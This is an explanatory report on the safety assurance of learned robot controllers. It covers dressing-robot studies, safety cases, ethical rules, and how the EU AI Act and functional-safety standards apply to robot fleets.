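Sun and colleagues report 89% success "over all 252 trials", but that total seems to include the rival methods. At 36 trials per method, 89% is about 32 successes. The tracking component helped a great deal with a windbreaker, raising coverage from 50% to 83%, but not with a vest or a shirt.

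Hao's robot has a serious weakness that the averages don't show. When participants lowered the arm, the sleeve hid it from the camera and could catch under the elbow, and some people pulled down hard on both the garment and the gripper. On average, the robot covered only 40% of the upper arm. Patients are likely to lower an arm whenever it gets tired.

The two force thresholds differ almost sevenfold. Hao and colleagues took theirs from an earlier dressing study, while Sun and colleagues do not explain theirs. The load on a joint also depends on where the force acts. A sideways pull on the hand of a straight arm, 60 cm from the shoulder, puts a torque of 10.8 N·m on the shoulder at 18 N and 72 N·m at 120 N.

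Neither paper reports that any participant had a mobility impairment. The two participants in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) were healthy members of the research group. But older volunteers are available, since *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) recruited 18 people aged 74 to 90 from one retirement community.

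Repeating trials on the same person is no substitute for testing more people. If all 12 of Hao's participants had been dressed without a dangerous event, up to 22% of similar people could still be at risk, at 95% confidence (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

### A safety case for one robot and one gown

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building a safety case. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole machine in its surroundings. It starts with the operating conditions and the hazardous situations that can arise in them, then covers safety requirements, design, failures, operation outside those conditions, and verification. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) covers the learned part, from its safety requirements through data, training and verification to its use in the full system. At each stage, developers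 produce evidence and the part of the argument it supports.

AMLAS suits Sun's policy, which learned from demonstrations, better than Clegg's, which learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In 2025, York researchers proposed AMLAS-RL, a version for reinforcement learning.

Suppose a hospital wants a robot that pulls the left sleeve of a gown onto a seated patient. **Every figure for this robot, here and in the rest of the section, is illustrative.**

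The operating conditions might require an adult patient who can sit unaided, is seated in a chair with armrests and locked wheels, and has no drip, recent fracture or fragile skin on the left arm. A physiotherapist has measured the shoulder and elbow. The hospital uses one model of gown, a member of staff is in the room, and the patient holds a stop button in the right hand.

| Hazard | How it could happen | Requirement |
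|---|---|---|
| Too much force on a joint | The robot pulls on a straight arm | The load on the shoulder stays below 15 N·m, which means at most 25 N at the hand |
| A fall | The patient leans out to reach the sleeve | The robot brings the sleeve within 10 cm of the hand and stops if the patient leans more than 15 degrees |
| A trapped limb | The sleeve catches on a thumb or an elbow | After 3 seconds without progress the robot backs off, and after a second failure it calls staff |

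Under AMLAS, developers assess whether the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For this robot, the data should include people who are both weak and stiff, people who lower an arm halfway through, and people of the age the ward treats. The developers need separate groups of people for training, their own tests and the final verification, and they should not see the verification group's data. If they retrain the robot on a failure from that group, they need new people for the next verification.

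Before the robot touches anyone, developers can use a search like that of He and colleagues to look for plausible human movements that make it fail. The final test needs real people. If 59 eligible patients complete it without a dangerous event, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that the robot endangers at most 5% of such patients (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). A 5% limit would be a poor result for a hospital, so the safety case cannot rest on the policy alone.

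*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a way to combine formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, using the results of each to improve the models or requirements of the others. Researchers used it to study a robot that hands a table leg to a person. The person's gaze, hand position and grip all had to be right before the handover.

### An arm lowered halfway up the sleeve

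The part of the safety case about Hao's hardest movement could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the patient lowers the arm while the sleeve is at the elbow, the pull on the arm stays below 25 N |
| Argument | A separate device opens the gripper when the pull reaches 15 N, whatever the policy commands, and the pull can rise by only 8.8 N before the gripper is open |
| Evidence | Stiffness tests of the gown (at most 200 N per metre), recordings of patients lowering an arm (at most 0.5 m/s), and 299 releases on a dummy arm, all below 25 N |
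| Open doubt | Some patients may move faster, a different gown may be stiffer, and 25 N may be too much for some shoulders |

The arm moves down at 0.5 m/s while the robot pulls up at 0.05 m/s, and the gripper takes 0.08 seconds to open. In that time the cloth stretches by 0.55 × 0.08 = 0.044 m, which at 200 N/m adds 8.8 N to the 15 N at which the device reacts, for a total of 23.8 N.

By the same calculation, a gown twice as stiff would increase the pull to 32.6 N. If the patient slips off the chair and the arm drops at 1.5 m/s, the pull reaches about 40 N. The hospital can control the gown's stiffness by specifying in the operating conditions which gowns may be used. A slip is harder to exclude, so the developers would have to build a faster release or show that a brief 40 N pull does no harm.

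Hao's policy takes about a second per step, so it could not react within 0.08 seconds. The release device therefore acts as the simplest kind of runtime filter. It needs its own force sensor and processor, because a fault in shared hardware could disable both the device and the policy. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* likewise calls for a nuclear inspection robot to have a safety system physically separate from its controls.

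Stopping the robot would not be enough to keep the patient safe, because a motionless gripper still holds the sleeve, and a patient who slides off the chair would hang by one arm. Opening the gripper is safer in most cases, but a patient who has been leaning on it may fall, so the developers have to test that case too.

### Consent, dignity and privacy as rules

A robot can meet all these limits and still violate a patient's privacy, for example by undressing them in front of an open door. York researchers have developed a way to write such concerns as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) requirements. Each rule has a trigger, a response and, where necessary, exceptions. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a care robot that should open the curtains when its user asks, unless the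 user is undressed.

Rules for the gown robot might include:

- When the sleeve is ready, the robot asks permission and waits for a yes. If the patient cannot speak, it waits for a sign that a member of staff confirms.
- When the patient says stop, the gripper opens within one second, unless the patient is leaning on it. In that case the robot holds still and calls staff.
- When dressing begins, the door or curtain is closed, unless the patient asks for it to stay open.
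- When the patient's chest is bare, the robot covers it within two minutes.
- When dressing ends, the robot deletes its camera images within an hour, unless there has been an incident.

Testers can check each rule against a log. Before anyone builds the robot, a program can also check the rules against one another by searching for a sequence of events in which no behaviour obeys them all. It would find such a conflict when a patient says stop after a minute and fifty seconds with a bare chest, because the robot would then have to let go of the gown and also cover the patient within ten seconds. Patients, nurses and lawyers, rather than the program, have to decide which rule takes priority. They might add a rule that the robot calls someone to bring a blanket.

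A log of a patient's consent does not show whether the patient understood the question. *Co-STAR* (2026), which put a therapy robot in the homes of people with dementia, recruited only people well enough to give informed consent and also asked a spouse or partner where there was one. A hospital could not as easily exclude patients who cannot give informed consent, because many who need help dressing have dementia. It could let them refuse by gesture, for example by pulling an arm away twice. The robot would then sometimes mistake a tremor for a refusal, but that is better than missing a real refusal.

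### Monitoring in use and reasons to stop

Some figures in the safety case are predictions about patients. If the developers expect the gripper to release in 2% of dressings, they should expect about four releases in 200 dressings on a ward. Ten or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so if the log shows that many, the patients, the gowns or the robot probably differ from those in the tests.

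The hospital should also record every use of the stop button, every call for staff and every force above 15 N, even when nobody is hurt. A fall in complaints can be misleading, because staff may have learned to hold the patient's arm for the robot. The robot would then depend on the staff, a third agent that the safety case does not mention.

Some events should end a single dressing, such as a stop command, a lean beyond the limit or the loss of a camera or force sensor. Others should take the robot out of service until someone has investigated:

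- any injury, or any force above 25 N;
- a failure of the gripper to open on command;
- a release rate that clearly exceeds the prediction;
- a change of gown, gripper or software that the tests did not cover.

If the robot adjusts its network to each patient, as in the work of He, Raghunathan and colleagues, the final test covers only the policy it starts with. The simplest solution is to keep the network fixed and let the robot adjust a few settings, such as speed and approach angle, within tested ranges.

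### The case against safety cases

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors. The people who wrote it had missed the danger because they assumed the aircraft was safe after the type had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a formality. About 40% of the hazards were still open when the contractor presented the work as finished.

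Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe. Someone writing a safety case for Hao's robot could truthfully cite 85% average coverage without mentioning the lowered arm.

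Defenders of safety cases reply that only bad ones have these faults. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, focused on the main risks and written by people who know the equipment. Defenders also recommend having an independent team attack the argument. For the gown robot, that team would choose the people for the final test and search for plausible movements that make the policy fail. But the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, who approved it without proper scrutiny. An independent team helps only if it has enough time, the data and the authority to refuse approval.

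Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), want a safety argument to include the reasons for doubting its claims, which they call defeaters. The developers have to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The "open doubt" row in the table above is a small example. It is useful only if somebody has to act on it, for example by measuring, before the robot enters a ward, how fast patients fall.

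Developers also have to update the safety case after incidents. If a gripper fails to open, they should repair it and correct the claim about the release device, along with every claim that relies on it. This does not prove that safety cases prevent accidents, and Leveson pointed out that little research had tested whether they do. But a safety case does at least record the 25 N figure so that a physiotherapist can object to it.

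### From one robot to a hospital fleet

A risk that seems acceptable for one robot can be unacceptable for a hundred. Suppose patients suddenly lower an arm in 2% of dressings, and the release device has passed 299 tests without a failure. Those tests can show only that the device fails in at most 1% of such cases, so a dangerous pull could occur as often as once in 5,000 dressings. At that rate, one robot that dresses ten patients a day would cause a dangerous pull about every 500 days, and a hundred robots would cause one about every five days.

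To bring that down to one a year across the fleet, the developers would need about 21,900 releases without a failure. A machine that pulls on a dummy arm once a minute could complete them in 15 days. The policy can't be tested as quickly, because its tests need new people. This is a strong reason to rest as much of the safety case as possible on the simple device.

The robots all use the same learned weights, so an unusual patient who makes one of them fail will probably make the others fail too. Every hospital therefore has to report failures to the same place, and the developers have to warn the other hospitals at once.

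Common-cause failures can also start outside the software. If a laundry that serves all the hospitals switches to a stiffer gown, the calculation for the lowered arm is wrong at every hospital on the same day. The fleet's safety case would therefore have to cover purchasing. Each ward would also need its own release rate, since a good average could hide a bad rate on a ward of stroke patients. New software should go to a few robots first, under the same monitoring.

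Somebody must also have the authority to stop every robot at once, and the hospitals must be able to manage without them. At five minutes each, a thousand dressings a day would take staff about 83 hours. Hospitals that have given up those staff will be reluctant to switch the robots off.

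## The same controller under European law and functional-safety standards

In the European Union, the evidence a robot maker must produce depends on what the robots are for, even if the software is identical. Suppose a learned policy routes 50 mobile robots around a site. It assigns jobs, chooses routes and decides which robot crosses a junction first. All the robots run the same network, and the maker freezes its weights before delivery. The maker sells the policy for four uses: carrying supplies in a hospital, positioning a medical device, protecting a road tunnel or an electricity substation, and moving stores for an army.

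The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and postponed those duties, so none of them applies yet.

### When a routing policy is high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a product, or a safety component of one, if the product falls under a law listed in Annex I and must be assessed by an outside body. Article 6(2) covers systems with uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic and electricity supply.

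Under the Omnibus, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), which predate the final text, describe the same aim of covering only AI that affects the safety of regulated products.

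The maker decides the routing policy's purpose and can describe it as saving time, but it has no such choice about what happens when the policy fails. If each robot has a scanner and brakes that stop it for people whatever the policy commands, the maker can argue that a routing failure causes only delay. A hospital could reply that ten robots jammed outside an operating theatre also endanger a patient. The amended definition does not specify whether a dangerous delay counts.

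### Four uses of one policy

| Use | Route into the AI Act | Where the duties come from | AI duties start | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital supplies | Article 6(1), Annex I, Section B | Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | The maker, or an outside body if learned software performs a safety function |
| Part of a medical device | Article 6(1), Annex I, Section A | Medical Device Regulation and AI Act | 2 August 2028 | An outside body |
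| Road traffic or electricity supply | Article 6(2), Annex III | AI Act | 2 December 2027 | The maker |
| Army only | None | National defence rules | – | The defence ministry |

Hospital supply robots are machines, so they fall under the Machinery Regulation, which will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on how the Commission words them.

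The Machinery Regulation already requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". That wording fits a policy that keeps learning after delivery better than one with frozen weights, so makers of frozen policies may argue that it does not cover their products. If the scanner and brakes are conventional and the policy only picks routes, the supply robots probably need no outside assessment and are not high-risk.

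In the medical case, suppose one robot carries an X-ray source and another carries the detector, and the policy moves them to opposite sides of a patient's bed. Under the Medical Device Regulation, X-ray equipment belongs to Class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes, and so does the software that drives it. Both must therefore be examined by a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority to assess products. In the United States, the FDA examines them itself.

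Medical devices stayed in Section A, so the AI Act will apply to them directly, alongside the Medical Device Regulation. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which duties it can limit because a product law already gives equal protection.

In the road tunnel, the robots drive out after a crash and block the lanes with barriers. In the substation, they patrol for overheating equipment and warn people to keep away. Both jobs are meant to protect people, so the policy counts as a safety component under Annex III. A European version of the speed-limit system on Interstate 24 would probably count as one too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms the earlier date, 2 December 2027, for critical infrastructure.

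But the tunnel robots are also machines. The Omnibus has a rule for systems that fall under both Annex III and a Section A law, but machinery is now in Section B. The text limits how the AI Act applies to machinery that is high-risk under Article 6(1), but does not mention machinery that is high-risk under Annex III. The most natural reading is that all the Annex III duties apply to the tunnel robots, but a maker would want the Commission to confirm this.

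If the maker lawfully sells at least one unit of a tunnel system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining the network is a significant change, so a maker that retrains often could lose the exemption.

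The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on use, so it covers an unmodified hospital robot in an army depot. If the army lends its robots to a civilian hospital after a flood, the Act can apply to that use. The Machinery Regulation has a narrower exclusion, for machines designed and built specially for military or police purposes, which would not cover the hospital robot. Engineers can still apply industrial safety standards to military equipment. *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) lists an international working group on functional safety in defence applications.

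### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The medical and infrastructure versions have to meet the following requirements directly. The Commission has to reflect them in the rules for machinery.

| Article | Main requirement | What it could mean for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, test against thresholds set in advance, and repeat this throughout the system's life | Test for two robots that wait for each other forever, as well as for collisions |
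| 10, data | Use relevant and representative data that fit the place of use and have as few errors as possible | Include the building's busiest mornings and its narrowest corridor |
| 11, documentation | Prepare a technical file that shows compliance | Record the version of the weights, the simulator and the test results |
| 12, logging | Record relevant events automatically | Keep each robot's observations and messages, with synchronised clocks |
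| 13, information for users | Explain the system's performance, limits and foreseeable dangers | State the largest number of robots and the minimum corridor width |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and safely stop the system | Give one supervisor a stop command that does not block every corridor |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Perform consistently and resist errors, faults and attacks | Keep working safely when messages arrive late |

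None of these articles sets a maximum failure rate. As under ISO 14971, the maker chooses the thresholds and has to defend them.

It is unclear how Article 10 applies to this policy. The article's quality rules cover training data "whenever such data sets are used", but the policy generates its own experience by trial and error in a simulator. If that experience counts as a data set, the maker has to show that the simulator represents the hospital, which means measuring the simulation gap. If it doesn't, the maker could comply with good test data alone, without justifying the simulator.

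### Who checks, and against which standards

The X-ray robots face a stricter outside check than the tunnel robots. A notified body must examine the X-ray system's compliance with Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act as part of the medical-device assessment. Bodies already approved for medical devices can do this provisionally if earlier reviews confirmed that they meet requirements such as competence and independence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

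Makers of infrastructure systems assess their own systems, and the AI Act does not require an outside review of the learned policy before sale. The Omnibus's list of AI systems for notified bodies includes only one group from Annex III, biometric systems such as face recognition. The substation robots are therefore left to self-assessment, although a fault in them could affect far more people than a fault in one X-ray machine. Road and energy operators usually have their own regulators, which may ask for more.

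Harmonised standards make self-assessment easier. These are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a product that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Late standards were one reason for the postponement. In August 2025, *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) listed many of the AI standards as drafts, including the one on logging. In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that there were still no harmonised standards for AI in machinery.

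In the meantime, the Omnibus lets machine makers rely on harmonised standards for the AI Act, once those exist. *CEN ISO/TR 22100-5* (2022), a CEN/ISO technical report on machine learning in machinery, covers automated guided vehicles. It offers only guidance, so following it does not create the legal presumption of conformity.

The shortage can also force a maker to pay for an outside assessment. Some product laws let makers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI in Section A, the maker can do this only if it also follows harmonised standards or official common specifications that cover all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

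### Safety integrity levels

Engineers could use functional-safety standards to specify a reliable brake long before the AI Act. These standards cover the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The basic standard is IEC 61508, and *AI at work* (2021) names IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 as the main standards derived from it for machinery.

Engineers first define a safety function, such as stopping the robot when the scanner detects a person within 1 metre. They then assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how severe and how likely the harm would be without it. For functions that operate continuously or often, each level has a permitted range for the rate of dangerous failures.

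| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in continuous use, on average |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Every 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Every 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Every 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Every 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one function on one machine. If each of the 50 robots has a stop function that only just meets SIL 2, the fleet would average one dangerous failure of that function about every 2.3 years of continuous running.

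These rates describe random hardware faults, such as a worn relay. Software errors are systematic: the same input produces the same error until someone changes the design. IEC 61508 therefore recommends software development techniques that become stricter at each level. Many of these techniques do not work for a network's weights, as with the aviation software standards. Replacing them with testing would be difficult, because demonstrating even the highest failure rate allowed under SIL 2 would take 3 million hours without a failure.

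The current edition, from 2010, contains little on AI. It lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and advises against using it at SIL 2 and above. According to Belliardi, a third edition was still in progress in May 2026.

### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) was the first international guide to this problem. It sorts uses of AI by how much they can influence a safety function.

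| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, with automatic decisions | A network decides when to brake for a person |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network looks for scanner faults and alerts a technician |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A program helps engineers to design the brake controller |
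| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect influence on it | The routing policy sends robots through crowds, so they have to brake more often |
| D | Outside, with enough separation to have no influence | A network forecasts demand for clean linen |

TR 5469 also defines three technology classes, summarised in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026). Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety techniques. They can do this only partly for Class II and not at all for Class III. A small network like those for ACAS Xu is a candidate for Class II because engineers can compare its output with a table. A routing policy for 50 robots may well be Class III.

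*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a commentary from KAN, a German body that deals with workplace-safety standards, objects that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is. A network that brakes a slow linen trolley and one that brakes a train would both be A1, so in practice the SIL would have to reflect the difference in danger.

The successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements as well as advice, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The standard is not finished. The comment period on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed in April 2026.

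### Why designers keep the learned part outside

A designer who puts the learned policy at level D can verify a short, conventional stop function with existing standards and leave the network out of the proof. The maker can also retrain the network without verifying the stop function again. Retraining a network inside the safety function would be a serious problem. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), a draft of TR 5469, warns that continued learning undermines verification because the behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

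Flehmig and colleagues apply this to ships that take on compressed hydrogen. If gas leaks into a closed space, one learned model estimates the size of the leak, and another forecasts where the gas will spread and indicates how certain the forecast is, so the crew can act early. A separate, conventional shutdown system closes the valves when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. The models have so far been tested only on recordings from an open-ended channel.

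Flehmig and colleagues classify their AI as level D. But if a reassuring forecast leads the crew to delay ventilation, the shutdown system will have to act more often, which is the indirect influence that defines level C. The forecast and the shutdown system can also use the same sensors, so one faulty reading could affect both.

The same distinction matters for the hospital fleet. If a scanner overlooks a person once in a million encounters and each of the 50 robots meets 100 people a day, the fleet has 5,000 encounters a day and one miss about every 200 days. If the maker retrains the policy for speed and it learns to cut through the main lobby, each robot might meet 1,000 people a day. The fleet would then have a miss about every 20 days, even with the scanner and brakes unchanged. The policy therefore belongs at level C, and its maker should have to limit the number of encounters.

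TR 5469 suggests three ways to contain a learned component, and designers can combine them. A conventional backup can take over when a monitor detects danger, as in the simplex arrangement for drones. A supervisor can hold the outputs within limits, as the runtime filters do. Several components can also vote, provided they are not copies of one network.

### When safety depends on coordination

This separation works well when a robot can make itself safe by stopping. In a hospital fire, however, 50 stopped robots could block the way out, so the safety function has to clear the corridor within a minute. One robot may have to reverse before another can leave, so the safety function needs the coordination that the learned policy was meant to provide.

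Designers who want to keep the learned policy outside the safety function also have to write a conventional method for coordinating the robots. They could borrow the block system from railways, which admits one train at a time to each section of track. With this system, engineers can prove that two robots never share a section, whatever commands the policy outputs.

Allowing only one robot in a section at a time reduces capacity. A robot moving at 1 metre per second occupies a 30-metre section for 30 seconds, so at most 120 robots an hour can use it. If robots travelling in the same direction could safely follow one another at 5-metre intervals, 720 an hour could pass. Shorter sections recover some of the lost capacity but need more position checks and messages.

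The designers could handle the fire case by building parking bays every 20 metres, so that a robot is never more than 10 metres, or 10 seconds, from one. Each robot would always need a reserved bay within reach, so the policy could send it only where a bay was free. The hospital would lose floor space and some of the efficiency it bought the policy for.

The alternative is to let the learned policy clear the corridor, which it might do faster than fixed rules, and treat it as level A1. But if the policy is Class III, the maker has no established way under TR 5469 to show that it is safe enough, and TS 22440 is not ready.

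### Two certified fleets in one corridor

A hospital may buy linen robots from one maker and medicine robots from another. Each fleet can pass its own maker's tests and still fail to coordinate with the other, as the two separately trained hospital robots did. The scanners would probably prevent a hard collision, but not a blocked corridor.

The EU Machinery Regulation covers part of this problem by treating machines that work towards the same end under joint control as one assembly. A contractor that connects both fleets to one traffic manager may become the legal manufacturer of that assembly and have to assess its risks. If the hospital leaves the fleets unconnected, there may be no assembly and therefore no manufacturer with that duty. This gives the hospital a legal reason to choose the less coordinated arrangement, although as an employer it must still assess the risks to its staff.

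The Medical Device Regulation goes further for devices that a maker intends for use in combination, requiring the whole combination to be safe. This would cover the X-ray source and detector even if they came from different makers, but not a linen robot that happens to drive between them. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions errors that arise from interaction with other systems, and Article 9 covers foreseeable risks. A maker can foresee that other robots will be present, but it cannot test against a competitor's network without access to it. The Omnibus strengthens the duty to share information between a maker and its suppliers, but competitors whose robots share a corridor are not each other's suppliers.

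Proposals to close this gap are at an early stage. Belliardi describes a planned series of standards on industrial multi-agent systems, IEC 63718, whose five parts would cover fundamentals, development, application, design patterns and performance indicators. None is specifically about hazards between different makers' products, although he argues that functional safety has to be considered from the start. He also says standards are missing for communication between agents, testing, and logs that auditors can use. Flehmig and colleagues cite several proposals to begin with the safety of the whole system and only then examine the AI.

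Industry already has some common message formats. VDA 5050, from Germany, lets one traffic manager direct vehicles from different makers, and a standard from the US group MassRobotics lets robots share their position and speed. But two fleets that exchange messages correctly can still end up waiting for each other.

Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. Five makers form ten pairs, and an update by one maker affects four of those pairs. If each maker releases four updates a year, 80 pair tests are needed annually, and these would still miss faults that appear only when three fleets operate together.

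Verification specialists can reduce the work on such problems with a method called assume–guarantee reasoning. The makers would agree on a fixed right-of-way rule, for example that the robot carrying medicine goes first and that ties go to the robot with the lower serial number. Engineers would prove once that robots that obey the rule never collide or wait forever at a crossing. Each maker would then only have to show that its own robots obey the rule, which takes 20 tests a year instead of 80. A runtime filter could enforce the rule regardless of what actions the learned policies output. Someone would still have to write the rule, make it binding on every maker, and decide what a robot should do when the one opposite has lost radio contact and cannot send its serial number.
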